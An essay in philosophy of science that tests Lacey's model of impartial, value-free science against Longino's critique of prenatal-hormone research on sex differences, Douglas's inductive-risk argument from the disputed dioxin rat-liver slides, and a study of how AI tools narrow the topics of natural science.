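The irony is defensible as long as current research poorly serves the outlook Lacey favours. A library that has almost only engineering books becomes more balanced if it buys some history. But the argument depends on the outlook being neglected, not on its merits, so it would also support other neglected groups, including some whose values Lacey dislikes. If agroecologists ever received most of the agricultural budget, the argument would count against giving them more.

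Neutrality also does not determine how much a funder should spend on each outlook. Equal shares would be unreasonable, since a particle accelerator costs more than a farm survey and some outlooks have few holders. But adding a strategy can be inexpensive. IRRI gave the Yunnan team $137,000 in 1997 and another $83,000 in 1999. Revilla and colleagues estimated that by 2000 the benefits to farmers were already 2.7 times the project's cost, with later benefits discounted by 15% a year. Some of the evaluators worked for IRRI or belonged to Zhu's team, so they had a stake in the result. Even if the true benefits were only half their estimate, the project would have repaid its cost.

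Lacey thinks that participatory democracy goes well with multi-strategy research, but the two can conflict. Most citizens might prefer to spend the whole budget on new medicines and high-yielding seed, and a minority's strategy would then get nothing, even if science is supposed to be neutral. A funding agency could reduce the conflict by reserving a small part of its budget for strategies without an established record, and by requiring each project to state in advance what result would count as failure. Elected bodies could set the size of the reserve, the people who expect to use the knowledge could help choose the questions, and specialists would still judge the findings.

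The Yunnan farmers played something like this role. They knew nothing about resistance genes, but they didn't want mixed seed, and their objection led to a better experiment. The researchers, not the farmers, determined whether blast had declined, by counting diseased branches in plots with and without the mixture.

Some people reply that none of this is realistic, because science has turned into technoscience and the institutions that pay for it will not support anything else. Lacey regards this as a political judgement, since it assumes that today's economic and political powers will defeat every challenge. He warns against identifying science with its present institutions. His example supports a little more optimism than he expresses, because the Asian Development Bank and the Chinese government helped pay for the rice project. But the method raised yields and incomes within two years,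 and the same institutions may be much less willing to pay for agroecologists to study land ownership or the power of seed companies.

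## Research on sex differences: whether cognitive and social values can be separated

The researchers in Yunnan could count diseased branches in the same way whatever they thought of agribusiness. Lacey's model requires this kind of independence from social values to be possible in every field. If scientists cannot tell cognitive values from social ones, they cannot keep social values out of M3, and politics will influence what counts as knowledge. The American philosopher of science Helen Longino has made the best-known case against a clean separation. She developed it partly by examining research that attributes differences in behaviour between the sexes to hormones acting before birth.

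### The hormone research

Congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH) is an inherited condition in which the adrenal glands typically lack an enzyme they need to make the hormone cortisol, and instead produce large amounts of androgens, a group of hormones that includes testosterone. Male fetuses normally have higher androgen levels than female fetuses. Girls with the classical form of CAH have high levels from early in fetal development, and many are born with partly male-looking genitals. Doctors lower these levels with drugs after diagnosis.

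In the early 1970s Anke Ehrhardt and Susan Baker compared 17 girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH) with 11 unaffected sisters, through interviews with the girls and their mothers. The girls with CAH were more often tomboys. They liked energetic outdoor play and the company of boys, and cared less about dolls and babies. Later researchers watched children play and also found that girls with CAH spent more time than other girls with toys such as trucks.

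The usual explanation, which Longino calls the linear-hormonal model, is a one-way causal chain in which androgens change how the fetal brain develops, and the altered brain later disposes the child to certain activities. *Can Sex Differences in Science Be Tied to the Long Reach of Prenatal Hormones?* describes the general view, brain organization theory, as one in which prenatal hormones start and shape a cascade of changes. Researchers have linked these changes to toy choice, personality, sexual orientation, and spatial, verbal and mathematical ability. Much of the evidence about the brain itself comes from animals. Female rats given testosterone around the time of birth, for example, later show more male mating behaviour.

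Berenbaum (2021) explains why researchers compare girls with CAH to unaffected girls. If the two groups behave differently, hormones probably contribute to the behaviour. If they behave alike, the likely cause of the sex difference is socialization or some other part of female biology, such as the sex chromosomes. Unaffected sisters make the best comparison because they share a home and many genes with the girls who have CAH. Some researchers also use a comparison group of girls with a milder form of CAH, which has effects only after birth. Because these girls also have a disease and receive treatment, comparing the two groups helps to rule out illness and medicine as the explanation.

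Data about toys support a conclusion about the fetal brain only if families treat girls with CAH much as they treat their sisters. But parents who saw that their daughter's genitals looked partly male may expect her to be boyish, and she may come to think of herself as unusual. Comparison with the girls who have milder CAH can't rule out these influences, since those girls' genitals are typically female. Researchers must also assume that androgens affect human brains roughly as they affect the brains of rats, and that children's behaviour divides into a masculine and a feminine kind, so that "tomboy" names something a hormone could cause.

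Longino holds that evidence works this way throughout science. Observation and experiment give scientific claims their firmest support, but background assumptions determine which hypothesis an observation supports. Someone who assumes that parents treat the sisters alike will take the interviews as evidence about brains, while someone who doubts this may take them as evidence about parents.

Researchers can test some of these assumptions. In 2005 Vickie Pasterski and her colleagues reported that parents gave daughters with CAH more praise for playing with girls' toys than they gave their unaffected daughters. This counts against the suspicion that the parents had made the girls boyish, but it doesn't rule out the influence of friends, teachers or television.

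### Longino's alternative and her criteria

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Longino preferred what she called a selectionist model, based on the work of the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. On this model, development before birth leaves the brain with a large and varied stock of connected groups of neurons. Experience then strengthens some of the connections and weakens others. In a passage that Chau quotes, she adds "self-inputs", which include memories and a person's image of herself. Hormones may affect the original stock, but what a girl does at ten also depends on what she has done before, what other people have told her and who she takes herself to be. (Chau calls the rival hormone model "behaviorist", which is confusing, because behaviourists explain conduct by stimuli in the environment.)

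Longino criticised the hormone research on grounds that any scientist could raise, such as the weakness of the comparison with animals. But she also openly gave a political reason for preferring the selectionist model. She wanted an account of behaviour that did not set limits in advance on what women could do.

Longino (1996) later generalised from cases like this one in *Cognitive and non-cognitive values in science*, which challenges the distinction between the two kinds of values. She proposes six criteria for good theories that feminist scientists have used. She regards two of them as practical: a theory should be useful for what people need now, and it should help to spread power more widely. Her argument relies on the other four: empirical adequacy, novelty, ontological heterogeneity and complexity of relationship.

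Empirical adequacy also appears on Lacey's list of cognitive values, but the other three compete with more traditional criteria. Novelty favours theories that depart from accepted ones, while the traditional criterion is consistency with them. Ontological heterogeneity favours theories that treat different kinds of thing as equally basic, and so competes with simplicity. A medical researcher who takes the male body as the standard human body has a simpler theory, but may recommend treatments that suit women badly. Complexity of relationship favours theories in which things act on each other over those in which one acts and another responds. For example, biologists once described the sperm as active and the egg as passive, but later found that both take an active part in fertilisation.

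Longino thinks a criterion's political significance depends on people's reasons for adopting it and on its effects in a particular field, so she does not regard novelty as inherently feminist or simplicity as inherently sexist. If the accepted theories in a field treat women as inferior, a scientist who insists on consistency with those theories will help to preserve that view, whatever she intends.

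### The challenge as an argument

Longino directed her criticism at the value-free ideal in general. Applied to Lacey's model, it runs as follows:

1. Data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, and under different assumptions the same data can support different hypotheses.
2. Where the data leave the choice between theories open, scientists turn to further criteria, such as simplicity or novelty.
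3. None of these criteria is the mark of a better theory in every context.
4. In some contexts, including research on sex differences, preferring one of these criteria to another has political effects, and people have political reasons for their preference.
5. In those contexts, scientists who choose a theory by such criteria are not choosing on cognitive grounds alone.
6. Impartiality requires them to choose on cognitive grounds alone.
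7. So in those contexts they cannot both choose a theory in this way and be impartial.

The premises are plausible. Philosophers with no interest in feminism have defended something close to the third. In *Science and Values*, Larry Laudan pointed out that a theory is not false just because it unifies less than another. But Lacey can accept the conclusion, because scientists don't have to accept either theory when the evidence and the cognitive values leave a question open.

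### Lacey's reply

Lacey answers that novelty, heterogeneity and complexity of relationship belong at M1, where they help researchers select a strategy and so decide what kinds of theory to develop. A feminist researcher has good reason to look for theories in which girls are agents and influences run in more than one direction, but a theory's complexity is not evidence for it. In a passage Chau quotes, Lacey reads Longino's objection to ontologically simple theories as a complaint that nobody has tested them against the kind of rival her criteria would produce, not as a claim that they are false. Feminist strategies are therefore necessary for a cognitive reason, since without such rivals scientists have not judged the hormone model by a high enough standard.

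Vacura thinks that what Lacey calls a strategy is mostly a choice of goals, which is a political matter outside science, and so would object that this has little to do with scientific method. The hormone dispute is a good counterexample. Both sides have the same goal, to explain why girls and boys behave differently, but they disagree about what kinds of cause an explanation may mention and what kinds of observation it has to fit.

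Chau supports Lacey's reply by distinguishing between being a cognitive value and having cognitive value. A feature is a cognitive value if scientists properly use it as a standard for judging theories, and it has cognitive value if it helps them arrive at theories that meet those standards. In an example Chau borrows from the philosopher Kristina Rolin, collaboration often improves theories because colleagues catch one another's mistakes, but nobody should accept a theory because several people worked on it. He treats complexity of relationship the same way. Looking for interaction helped biologists find the theory of the active egg, but they were right to prefer it because it fitted the observations better.

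Lacey had already made nearly the same distinction in his 2003 article, where he says that a methodological rule has cognitive value if it helps to produce or confirm theories that show the cognitive values. He adds, citing Longino, that scientific institutions organised around certain social values may have cognitive value too. So he avoids assuming that a practice cannot be both rational and social, a mistake that Longino finds on both sides of the wider dispute about science.

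### How far the reply works

The reply works well for the three criteria that Longino sets against the traditional ones. In CAH, for example, a faulty gene causes an enzyme to be missing, which leads to high androgen levels. That explanation is simple, runs in one direction, and is correct. A scientist who counted complexity of relationship as evidence would have held its simplicity and single direction against it.

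Chau's distinction does not establish this by itself. His claim that only the traditional cognitive values justify accepting a theory assumes that the traditional list is right, which is what Longino questions. The test Lacey used against social usefulness gives a better reason. It requires that a cognitive value not exclude otherwise promising theories. A rule that theories must be novel would exclude sound old ones, and a rule that they must be complex would have excluded the enzyme explanation.

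The same test counts against simplicity, since a rule that theories must be simple would have excluded the account of the egg as active. Lacey's 2003 list does not include simplicity, so much of Longino's criticism of the traditional criteria does not apply to him. Consilience is more open to criticism, because a theory can draw support from neighbouring fields by sharing their mistakes. A theory of female inferiority might once have looked strong for that reason.

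Chau also argues that critics of biased research need the distinction themselves. The Scholar & Feminist Online describes how null results in research on sex differences tend to go unpublished because editors find it uninteresting that girls and boys did the same thing, so readers mostly see the studies that found a difference. Del Giudice (2023) argues from the other side that egalitarian ideology, including most present-day feminism, distorts psychologists' work on sex and gender. Both are complaints that something other than the evidence has influenced what people believe. If political values could properly count at M3, each side could answer that its own values were the right ones, and Lacey warns that only power would then settle the matter.

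Longino can answer that a bias is an assumption that has escaped criticism, and that a community is objective to the extent that it exposes its assumptions to criticism. She asks for recognised places to publish criticism, responses to it, publicly shared standards and equality of intellectual authority. Such a community would probably have noticed the missing null results. She also keeps empirical adequacy among her criteria, and does not want science to follow anyone's wishes. In practice she and Lacey would give a hormone researcher much the same advice. They would disagree if critics of every outlook had been heard and the data still fit two theories. Longino could then let the community choose between them by its other shared standards, including those with political weight, while Lacey would have scientists wait.

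The hardest part of her challenge concerns empirical adequacy. A theory has to fit certain kinds of data, and Lacey agrees that social values may help to select those kinds. Chau accepts this too, but sees no threat in it because values can interact and still be distinct. Lacey had conceded in 1997 that cognitive and social values appear inseparably in any actual theory. This does not undermine his position as long as competing theories have to fit the same data, as both accounts of fertilisation did.

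### When the two sides do not share their data

Suppose two teams want to know why fewer women than men become engineers. One team thinks prenatal androgens incline people towards working with things. It gives an occupational questionnaire to women with and without congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH). For larger samples, it measures the ratio of index to ring finger length, which some researchers use as a sign of hormone exposure before birth. The other team uses a strategy of the kind Lacey calls feminist, which aims to discover what possibilities are open to human agents and what enlarges or reduces them. It follows engineering students for ten years and records what they hoped for, how their supervisors treated them and the reasons some give for leaving.

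Each team's theory may fit its own data. But one team uses "interest in engineering" to mean a score, the other uses it to mean a woman's reason for acting, and neither can fully translate the other's term. Chau thinks scientists can compare theories from different strategies if their constraints and data overlap enough, but these overlap very little. Lacey's definition of impartiality does not help either, because in the version Vacura reproduces, each theory must fit the data appropriate to its own strategy. This is fair to both teams but provides no common scale, so nobody can say whether a close fit with two thousand questionnaires is better or worse than a convincing explanation of sixty careers.

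Sometimes the teams do not need a common scale, because their theories do not contradict each other. If one team claims that androgens account for part of the average difference in scores, and the other claims to know why these particular students left, both may be right. But the teams might also disagree about what would happen if employers and teachers treated women and men alike. If one predicts that most of the gap would remain and the other that it would nearly close, they cannot both be right, and no existing country provides a clear test.

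On Lacey's model, scientists should accept neither prediction. This is right, but it makes impartiality more a rule for withholding judgement than a method of ranking theories. Impartiality also has to be stricter than Lacey says. In his 1997 article, he allows that reasonable scientists may rank the cognitive values differently. One who cares most about precision will favour the questionnaires, and one who cares most about explanatory power may favour the life histories. If these preferences follow political lines, scientists could not tell from his list of cognitive values that politics had decided the matter. They could guard against this by accepting a theory only if it beats its rivals under every reasonable ranking. Much of what psychologists now believe about the sexes would then become an open question again.

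Someone also has to define the phenomenon to be explained. If a funding agency asks for research on "differences in measured interests", the hormone team's theory can be accepted for that domain without accounting for the interviews. Scientists could judge the theory impartially and still mislead a reader who took it to explain why women leave engineering. Lacey's requirement that theories be accepted relative to a domain prevents this error only if people remember the domain when they repeat the result.

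The best remedy is to find data that both sides have to explain, and researchers have had some success doing this with children's toys. In 2016 Melissa Hines and her colleagues reported an experiment in which they told children that certain toys were for girls or for boys, and let them watch women and men choose between objects. Girls with CAH paid less attention than other girls to which toys were said to be for girls, and they copied the women less. Prenatal androgens may therefore affect play partly by changing how a girl responds to what she learns about her own sex. This account gives hormones a role, as the linear model requires, but it also includes the kind of interaction with social learning that Longino wanted scientists to look for. No one has found an equally direct experiment for careers, which take decades to unfold and which researchers cannot assign at random.

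## Dioxin and cancer in rats: whether accepting a result requires social values

The toxicologists who argued over dioxin disagreed about how many rats had tumours, although they had the same microscope slides. Two teams who study careers, one with questionnaires and the other with life histories, have few data in common by comparison. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues from the toxicologists' disagreement that where an error could foreseeably harm people, scientists need social values to decide both how to classify their data and whether the evidence is sufficient. Her conclusion threatens Lacey's model even if Longino was wrong about the cognitive values.

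### Three readings of the same slides

Dioxin here means TCDD, the most toxic of a family of chlorinated compounds that form as by-products when people burn waste, bleach paper or make certain herbicides. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published an experiment in which they fed TCDD to rats for two years, nearly a natural lifetime. They gave three groups daily doses of 1, 10 or 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, and a control group none. The study became the most cited cancer test of TCDD and the basis for many risk assessments, according to a draft review by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2003). The results for the females' livers attracted the most attention.

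Pathologists have read the slides of those livers at least three times. Dow published the first count in 1978. Robert Squire made the second in 1980, at the EPA's request. In 1990 a panel of seven pathologists, assembled by the contractor PATHCO, made the third at the paper industry's request. The table shows how many female rats had liver tumours, benign or malignant, according to each count.

| Daily dose (ng/kg) | 1978, Dow | 1980, Squire for the EPA | 1990, panel for the paper industry |
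|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 (10%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 2 of 86 (2%) |
| 1 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 10 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| 100 | 34 of 50 (68%) | 33 of 47 (70%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

Douglas recounts that pathologists revised their categories for abnormal growths in rat livers in the mid-1980s, which prompted the third reading, although nobody had repeated the experiment. The pathologists hoped the new categories would be clearer, but the seven experts disagreed about how to apply them and resorted to voting. The published account called it a consensus when four of the seven agreed. Maine then relaxed its water-quality standards based on the new counts.

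Douglas's argument does not depend on anyone having cheated. The EPA's reader found the most tumours and the paper industry's panel the fewest, which may look suspicious, but the new categories could explain much of the drop in 1990.

In all three readings, rats on the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than the controls, and rats on the lowest dose did not. The readings differ on the size of the effect. At 10 nanograms, the tumour rate was 35 percentage points above the control rate in Squire's reading and 16 points above it in the panel's. But the panel's reading gives the larger ratio, nearly eight times the control rate compared with about three times in Squire's. Regulators mostly want to know how many extra cancers to expect, so for them the panel's counts made dioxin look safer.

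Later research supports the conclusion that dioxin causes cancer. The National Toxicology Program's *Target Organs and Levels of Evidence for TR-521* gives the results of a new test on female rats, which went to peer review in 2004. At the highest dose, 13 of 53 rats had benign liver tumours (adenomas) and 25 of 53 had bile duct cancer, while none of the 53 controls had either. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes TCDD as a human carcinogen. But the new test used a different rat sub-strain, diet and dosing schedule, so it can't show which reading of the old slides was right.

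### Inductive risk

Douglas's argument goes back to the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 article "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments". Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, it takes better evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain too much of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as scientists, and not only as citizens who use science.

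Hempel named the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". He distinguished four outcomes: scientists may accept a true hypothesis, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one. He held that nobody can write a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses without saying how good or bad each outcome is. When a hypothesis doesn't lead to any course of action, Hempel thought scientists could rate the outcomes by the goals of science, such as reliable and extensive knowledge. Lacey could agree with him about pure research, but the dispute is about research that people will act on.

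Hempel considered only the final decision to accept or reject a hypothesis, but Douglas finds inductive risk at earlier stages too. A pathologist who classifies every doubtful growth as harmless will miss some tumours, so dioxin will look safer than it is and regulators may protect the public too little. One who classifies every doubtful growth as a tumour will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and companies may have to pay for needless precautions.

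An invented example shows how moving a cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A pathologist grades one slide from each of 100 livers, from 1 (looks normal) to 5 (clearly a tumour). Suppose 20 of the livers have tumours, which she cannot know. She gives ten of these a 5, six a 4, three a 3 and one a 2. Of the 80 livers without tumours, she gives four a 4, twelve a 3 and the rest a lower grade. She has to decide which grades to report as tumours.

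| Grades reported as tumours | Tumours found | Tumours missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 19 | 1 | 16 |

If she lowers the cut-off from 4 to 3, she finds three more tumours but raises twelve more false alarms. This is worthwhile only if missing a tumour is at least four times as bad as raising a false alarm. If she raises the cut-off from 4 to 5, she avoids four false alarms but misses six more tumours, which is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least one and a half times as bad as a missed tumour. If she chooses 4 because it gives the fewest errors, she treats the two errors as equally bad, and someone who drinks from a polluted river may disagree.

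To guard against bias, scientists often don't tell the pathologist which slides come from dosed animals. If she is equally strict with both groups, and both contain the same number of doubtful slides, her strictness will hardly affect the difference between their tumour rates. Douglas supports blinding but argues it could not fully work here. Livers from the two higher doses showed signs of poisoning that any pathologist would recognise, and most of the doubtful growths were in those livers. If the 100 invented slides all came from dosed rats and the controls had no doubtful growths, lowering the cut-off from 4 to 3 would raise the apparent tumour rate from 20% to 35% and leave the control rate unchanged.

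Douglas holds that when scientists accept a result, they may use values only to help decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, which she calls an indirect role. A pathologist who called a growth harmless because she wanted lenient rules would be giving values a direct role, and Douglas forbids this as firmly as Lacey does. Douglas also sees no need for social values where error is very unlikely, or where a mistake would affect nobody outside the field, as in research on the coherence of atom beams.

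The two roles are easier to distinguish in theory than in a laboratory. Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, doubts that the distinction helps much in policing how values influence science. A pathologist who wants lenient regulation can tell her colleagues, and even herself, that she is only asking for strong evidence.

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that scientists could avoid such judgements by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and leaving others to decide whether that is probable enough for their purposes. Rudner had already objected that a scientist would still have to accept the claim that the probability is, say, 0.99. Chau thinks this objection is confused, because further tests may raise or lower the probability of the hypothesis but do not make the figure of 0.99 itself more probable. He grants that scientists must still ask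 whether the evidence behind the figure is reliable.

That question leads back to the slides, because a scientist needs a tumour count to calculate the probability that dioxin causes cancer. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, adds that epidemiologists often learn causes of death from death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer. Nobody knows the error rate well enough to include it in the calculation.

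### Adopting, holding and endorsing

Lacey can reply that "accepting a hypothesis" can mean several different things. In *‘Holding’ And ‘Endorsing’ Claims In The Course Of Scientific Activities*, Lacey (2015) argues that scientists may adopt, hold or endorse a claim at different moments of their work. They adopt a claim when they let it guide research. For example, a toxicologist may design an experiment around the idea that dioxin causes tumours by poisoning the liver, without yet believing it. They hold a claim when they judge it established, which Lacey's earlier writings call accepting it. Endorsing a claim is the judgement people make at M5, when they decide whether to act on it.

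Social values have a proper role in endorsing a claim. They may also give someone a reason to adopt one, since they may influence which research is worth doing. But a claim counts as established only after it has passed tests of the highest recognised standard, regardless of what anyone hopes or fears. On this view, Rudner's drug manufacturer has to decide whether to endorse the claim that the drug is safe. He may reasonably demand better evidence than a maker of belt buckles would, but neither manufacturer's decision determines what belongs to scientific knowledge.

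Chau explains that people can endorse a claim without accepting it. They may have to act before good evidence is available, or the action may have small downsides and large potential benefits. But in Lacey's view, they cannot accept a claim without endorsing it. Someone who refuses to act on a claim because it is too uncertain implies that further tests could make it more certain. If such tests exist, the claim has not yet met the highest standards, so nobody should have accepted it.

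The distinction works well for another dispute about dioxin, over whether there is a dose below which it causes no cancer. Toxicologists traditionally assume that every poison has such a threshold. Researchers who studied radiation came to think otherwise, because a single hit of radiation can produce the mutant cell from which a tumour grows. Dioxin apparently promotes the growth of cells that have already mutated, rather than damaging DNA itself, so it is unclear which assumption applies.

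Supporters of a threshold point out that 8 of the 9 livers in which the 1990 panel found tumours at 10 nanograms showed signs of poisoning, as did all 18 at 100 nanograms. If the poisoning caused the tumours, doses too low to poison the liver should cause none. Critics reply that the poisoning may have accompanied the tumours without causing them, and that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a rare effect at the lowest dose. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a threshold set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

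Douglas argues that toxicologists have to weigh these consequences when they choose an interpretation. Lacey can answer that they should accept neither interpretation, because the evidence is insufficient for both. A toxicologist may still advise regulators to assume that there is no threshold, because wrongly assuming one could lead to deaths. She would then be endorsing a claim, and anyone who weighed the consequences differently could object without disputing her biology.

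Douglas does not think this defence succeeds. In her essay against the value-free ideal, she counts Lacey among its defenders and quotes his 1999 warning that without it science would lose "all prospects of gaining significant knowledge". According to Chau, Douglas also objects in her 2009 book that Lacey defines acceptance by whether a theory needs more research and ignores whether people should base decisions on it. Chau replies that endorsement covers those decisions, and concludes that Lacey's model leaves room for inductive risk.

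Douglas's classification of Lacey depends partly on how she defines the value-free ideal. She takes it to concern only the internal stages of science, where scientists choose methods, describe data and interpret results. But she counts the choice of method as internal, and scientists partly make that choice at M1, where Lacey allows social values a role. So even by her own definition, he defends only part of the ideal.

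### Slides come before theories

Lacey's reply covers what scientists should do once they have their evidence, but the pathologists were still producing it, which places them at M2 in his scheme. Once the panel has reported 9 tumours in 50 rats, a scientist can judge impartially whether a theory fits that number. But if concern for public health or for the paper industry influenced what the panel counted as a tumour, it has also influenced which theory she accepts.

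Lacey could treat the classification of each slide as a claim that must itself meet the highest standards. Classifications of the doubtful slides would fail, because seven trained people using the same categories could not agree on them. Pathologists would then have to report those slides as doubtful. In the invented example, the pathologist would report 10 clear tumours, 65 livers with no serious sign of one and 25 she could not classify.

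Scientists could then accept only conclusions that hold on every reasonable way of classifying the doubtful slides. In all three readings of the real slides, dioxin raised the rate of liver tumours at the two higher doses, so scientists could accept that it did without deciding which error is worse. They could not accept a precise figure for the increase. Other readings are possible, but it is hard to think of a reasonable standard by which tumours would appear mainly in the controls. Douglas could agree with this much, since she thinks values matter little where there is almost no chance of error.

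A regulator who knows that large doses cause tumours in rats still has to estimate what very small doses do to people, and that estimate cannot meet Lacey's standard. If 1 nanogram raised the tumour rate by one percentage point, Kociba's experiment could not have detected it. By the standard formula, researchers who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would need almost 15,000 rats in each group. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year test with 200 rats. At the same price per rat, a test with a dosed group and a control group of that size would cost more than $400 million, and it still would not show what the dose does to people.

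Such an experiment also shows a problem with the phrase "highest recognised standards". If a claim meets them only when nobody knows how to reduce the uncertainty further, toxicologists will accept almost nothing, because they can always use more rats. Chau's version of the standard refers to reducing the uncertainty by a significant degree, but someone has to decide what degree is significant and whether it is worth $400 million. These look like the judgements Rudner had in mind. Lacey's standard suits the motion of projectiles, where physicists would learn nothing from another thousand trials, but in much of the science behind regulation, including the claims about the long-term risks of crops, more data would still reduce the uncertainty.

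### When scientists can accept very little

If scientists seldom accept claims of this kind, a rule about acceptance will seldom affect what regulators do. Most of the research that matters to regulators will end in endorsement, where Lacey and Douglas both want scientists to weigh the harms of error. In that case, they disagree much less than Douglas's classification of Lacey suggests.

Impartiality is still useful because it requires scientists to say openly when they are endorsing a claim they have not established. A Maine resident told that the 1990 counts showed dioxin to be less dangerous might think she had to dispute the pathology. If officials had told her that they found the lower counts good enough to act on, she could have asked why they preferred to risk missing tumours.

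Impartiality can also apply to how strongly evidence supports a claim, rather than to whether scientists should accept it. Chau suggests that Lacey could do without acceptance altogether. At M3, scientists would judge how probable the evidence makes each theory, and revise their judgement as new evidence came in. This would avoid an awkward consequence of Lacey's view, that scientists who invent a better test must say that they had accepted their theory too soon, or that it is no longer soundly accepted. Impartiality would forbid anyone to raise or lower a probability because of what they wanted to be true, and it would apply to every study used in regulation, however weak. Scientists would often have to give a range of probabilities, though, because the tumour counts also have a range.

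This is less than Lacey wants from impartiality. He hopes to identify a body of knowledge that people of any political outlook have equal reason to accept. For dioxin, that body would include the finding that high doses cause tumours in rats, but little that would help a regulator decide where to set a limit.

### The current debate

Lacey's position on M3 has become a minority view. Hicks (2014), in *A New Direction for Science and Values*, calls it isolationism, describes Lacey as one of its important advocates, and attributes the rapid move away from it largely to feminist philosophers and Douglas's revival of inductive risk. Hicks objects that the moments of science sometimes cannot be separated. Archaeologists used to treat stone weapons as the most important evidence about early humans and neglect the simpler flake tools found around dwellings, which they assumed women had made. Feminist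 critics changed which tools researchers studied, and so changed what a theory of human origins had to explain. Lacey would place this change at M1, as he does with Longino's criteria. But deciding what counts as a tumour also affects both what researchers study and what a theory has to explain, and this decision is harder to assign to one moment.

Some philosophers still defend a revised value-free ideal. In *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, Stamenkovic (2023) argues that scientists should minimise the influence of social values on what they accept, although they cannot always exclude it. He wants them to state their uncertainties clearly and keep the body of scientific knowledge separate from claims that people merely act on. An agency that fears a serious danger could then act on weaker evidence without adding the claim to scientific knowledge. He names Gregor Betz, Sven Ove Hansson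 and Lacey as among the few who resist the value-laden turn. Also in 2023, Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga argued that value freedom is worth pursuing even if scientists never fully achieve it.

Stamenkovic's proposal closely resembles Lacey's distinction between accepting and endorsing. One of his reasons is that people should be able to decide by their own values instead of the scientists'. He also worries that the public will trust science less if scientists let values influence their conclusions. One online experiment he cites tended to support this, while another found no general loss of trust.

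Many philosophers now assume that values influence scientific conclusions and ask how to prevent the wrong values from doing so. Some want scientists to disclose their values so that others can correct for them. Others want the public or its representatives to tell scientists which values to use. In *Managing Values in Science* (2024, published in 2025), Winsberg argues that neither plan can work in practice, because nobody can list the relevant values for others to use. He imagines a pedestrian who asks an expert whether she can cross the road before a truck arrives. The expert's answer depends both on when he expects the truck and on how bad he thinks it would be for her to be hit, and he may be unable to say how much each contributed.

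For Winsberg, a person's values are the preferences that would make sense of their choices, whether or not they are aware of them. A pathologist who reports grade 3 as a tumour is choosing as if missing a tumour were at least four times as bad as a false alarm, even if she has never thought of that number. If Winsberg is right, Lacey's and Stamenkovic's divisions of labour are also in difficulty, because both require scientists to keep what they know separate from what they think is worth the risk.

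Winsberg's argument is strongest for complicated computer models, such as those used to forecast the effects of measures against COVID-19. Their builders make so many choices that nobody could list the preferences behind each one. For the slides, the 1990 panel could have done something simpler than disclose its values, by publishing how many of its seven members saw a tumour in each liver. Anyone could then have counted the livers with at least two votes, or at least five, and seen how much the apparent danger of dioxin depended on the four-vote rule.

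## Machine learning in the natural sciences: whether a tool carries a strategy

A toxicologist could now use machine learning to read the rat slides. In machine learning, people fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. She would give the program thousands of slides that pathologists had already labelled, and it would adjust its internal numbers until its output mostly matched the labels. It could then sort new slides in seconds.

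Using this tool might also change what she studies, because a problem that comes with thousands of labelled examples will look more attractive than one that doesn't. The program also labels each slide without explaining how dioxin causes tumours. If machine learning determines which kinds of data researchers seek and which kinds of theory they consider, scientists who take it up for convenience have already adopted a strategy, which is Lacey's M1 decision, perhaps without noticing.

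### Evidence from 41 million papers

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the breadth of science. They compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, using 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out the social sciences, as well as computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods.

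The researchers trained a language model, BERT, to recognise AI papers by title and abstract. Its first examples came from eight AI journals and conferences. They then used the model to identify more AI venues and trained it again on papers from those. Twelve experts checked a sample of 1,320 papers, with three labelling each one. The experts agreed almost perfectly, and the model's F1 score against their labels, which falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.875 out of a maximum of 1. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Many of these used older techniques such as principal component analysis, a method over a century old that condenses many measurements into a few, so most of the evidence does not concern chatbots.

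To measure breadth, the team used a program that turns a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar lists, so each paper has a position in a space of 768 dimensions. The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random from a field, found the average position c of each group, and measured how far the group's most distant paper lay from it:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

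Here pᵢ is the position of paper i, and KE stands for "knowledge extent". They repeated the draw 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

A maximum depends on a single outlying paper, but AI papers were also more concentrated when measured by entropy, which reflects the whole distribution. A harder objection to dismiss is that some of the 4.63% could reflect shared methods rather than shared topics. Abstracts describe both, so a paper on skin cancer and one on heart failure may lie closer together partly because both describe a neural network.

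Hao and colleagues state in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". Their measurement supports a weaker claim, because it compares two groups of papers and does not track science as a whole over time. If AI papers cluster in the middle of a field and everyone else carries on as before, the field still covers the same range of topics. It narrows only if scientists abandon other topics to join the cluster. Hao and colleagues give a reason to expect this, since scientists who use AI do better in their careers, but they do not observe the narrowing itself.

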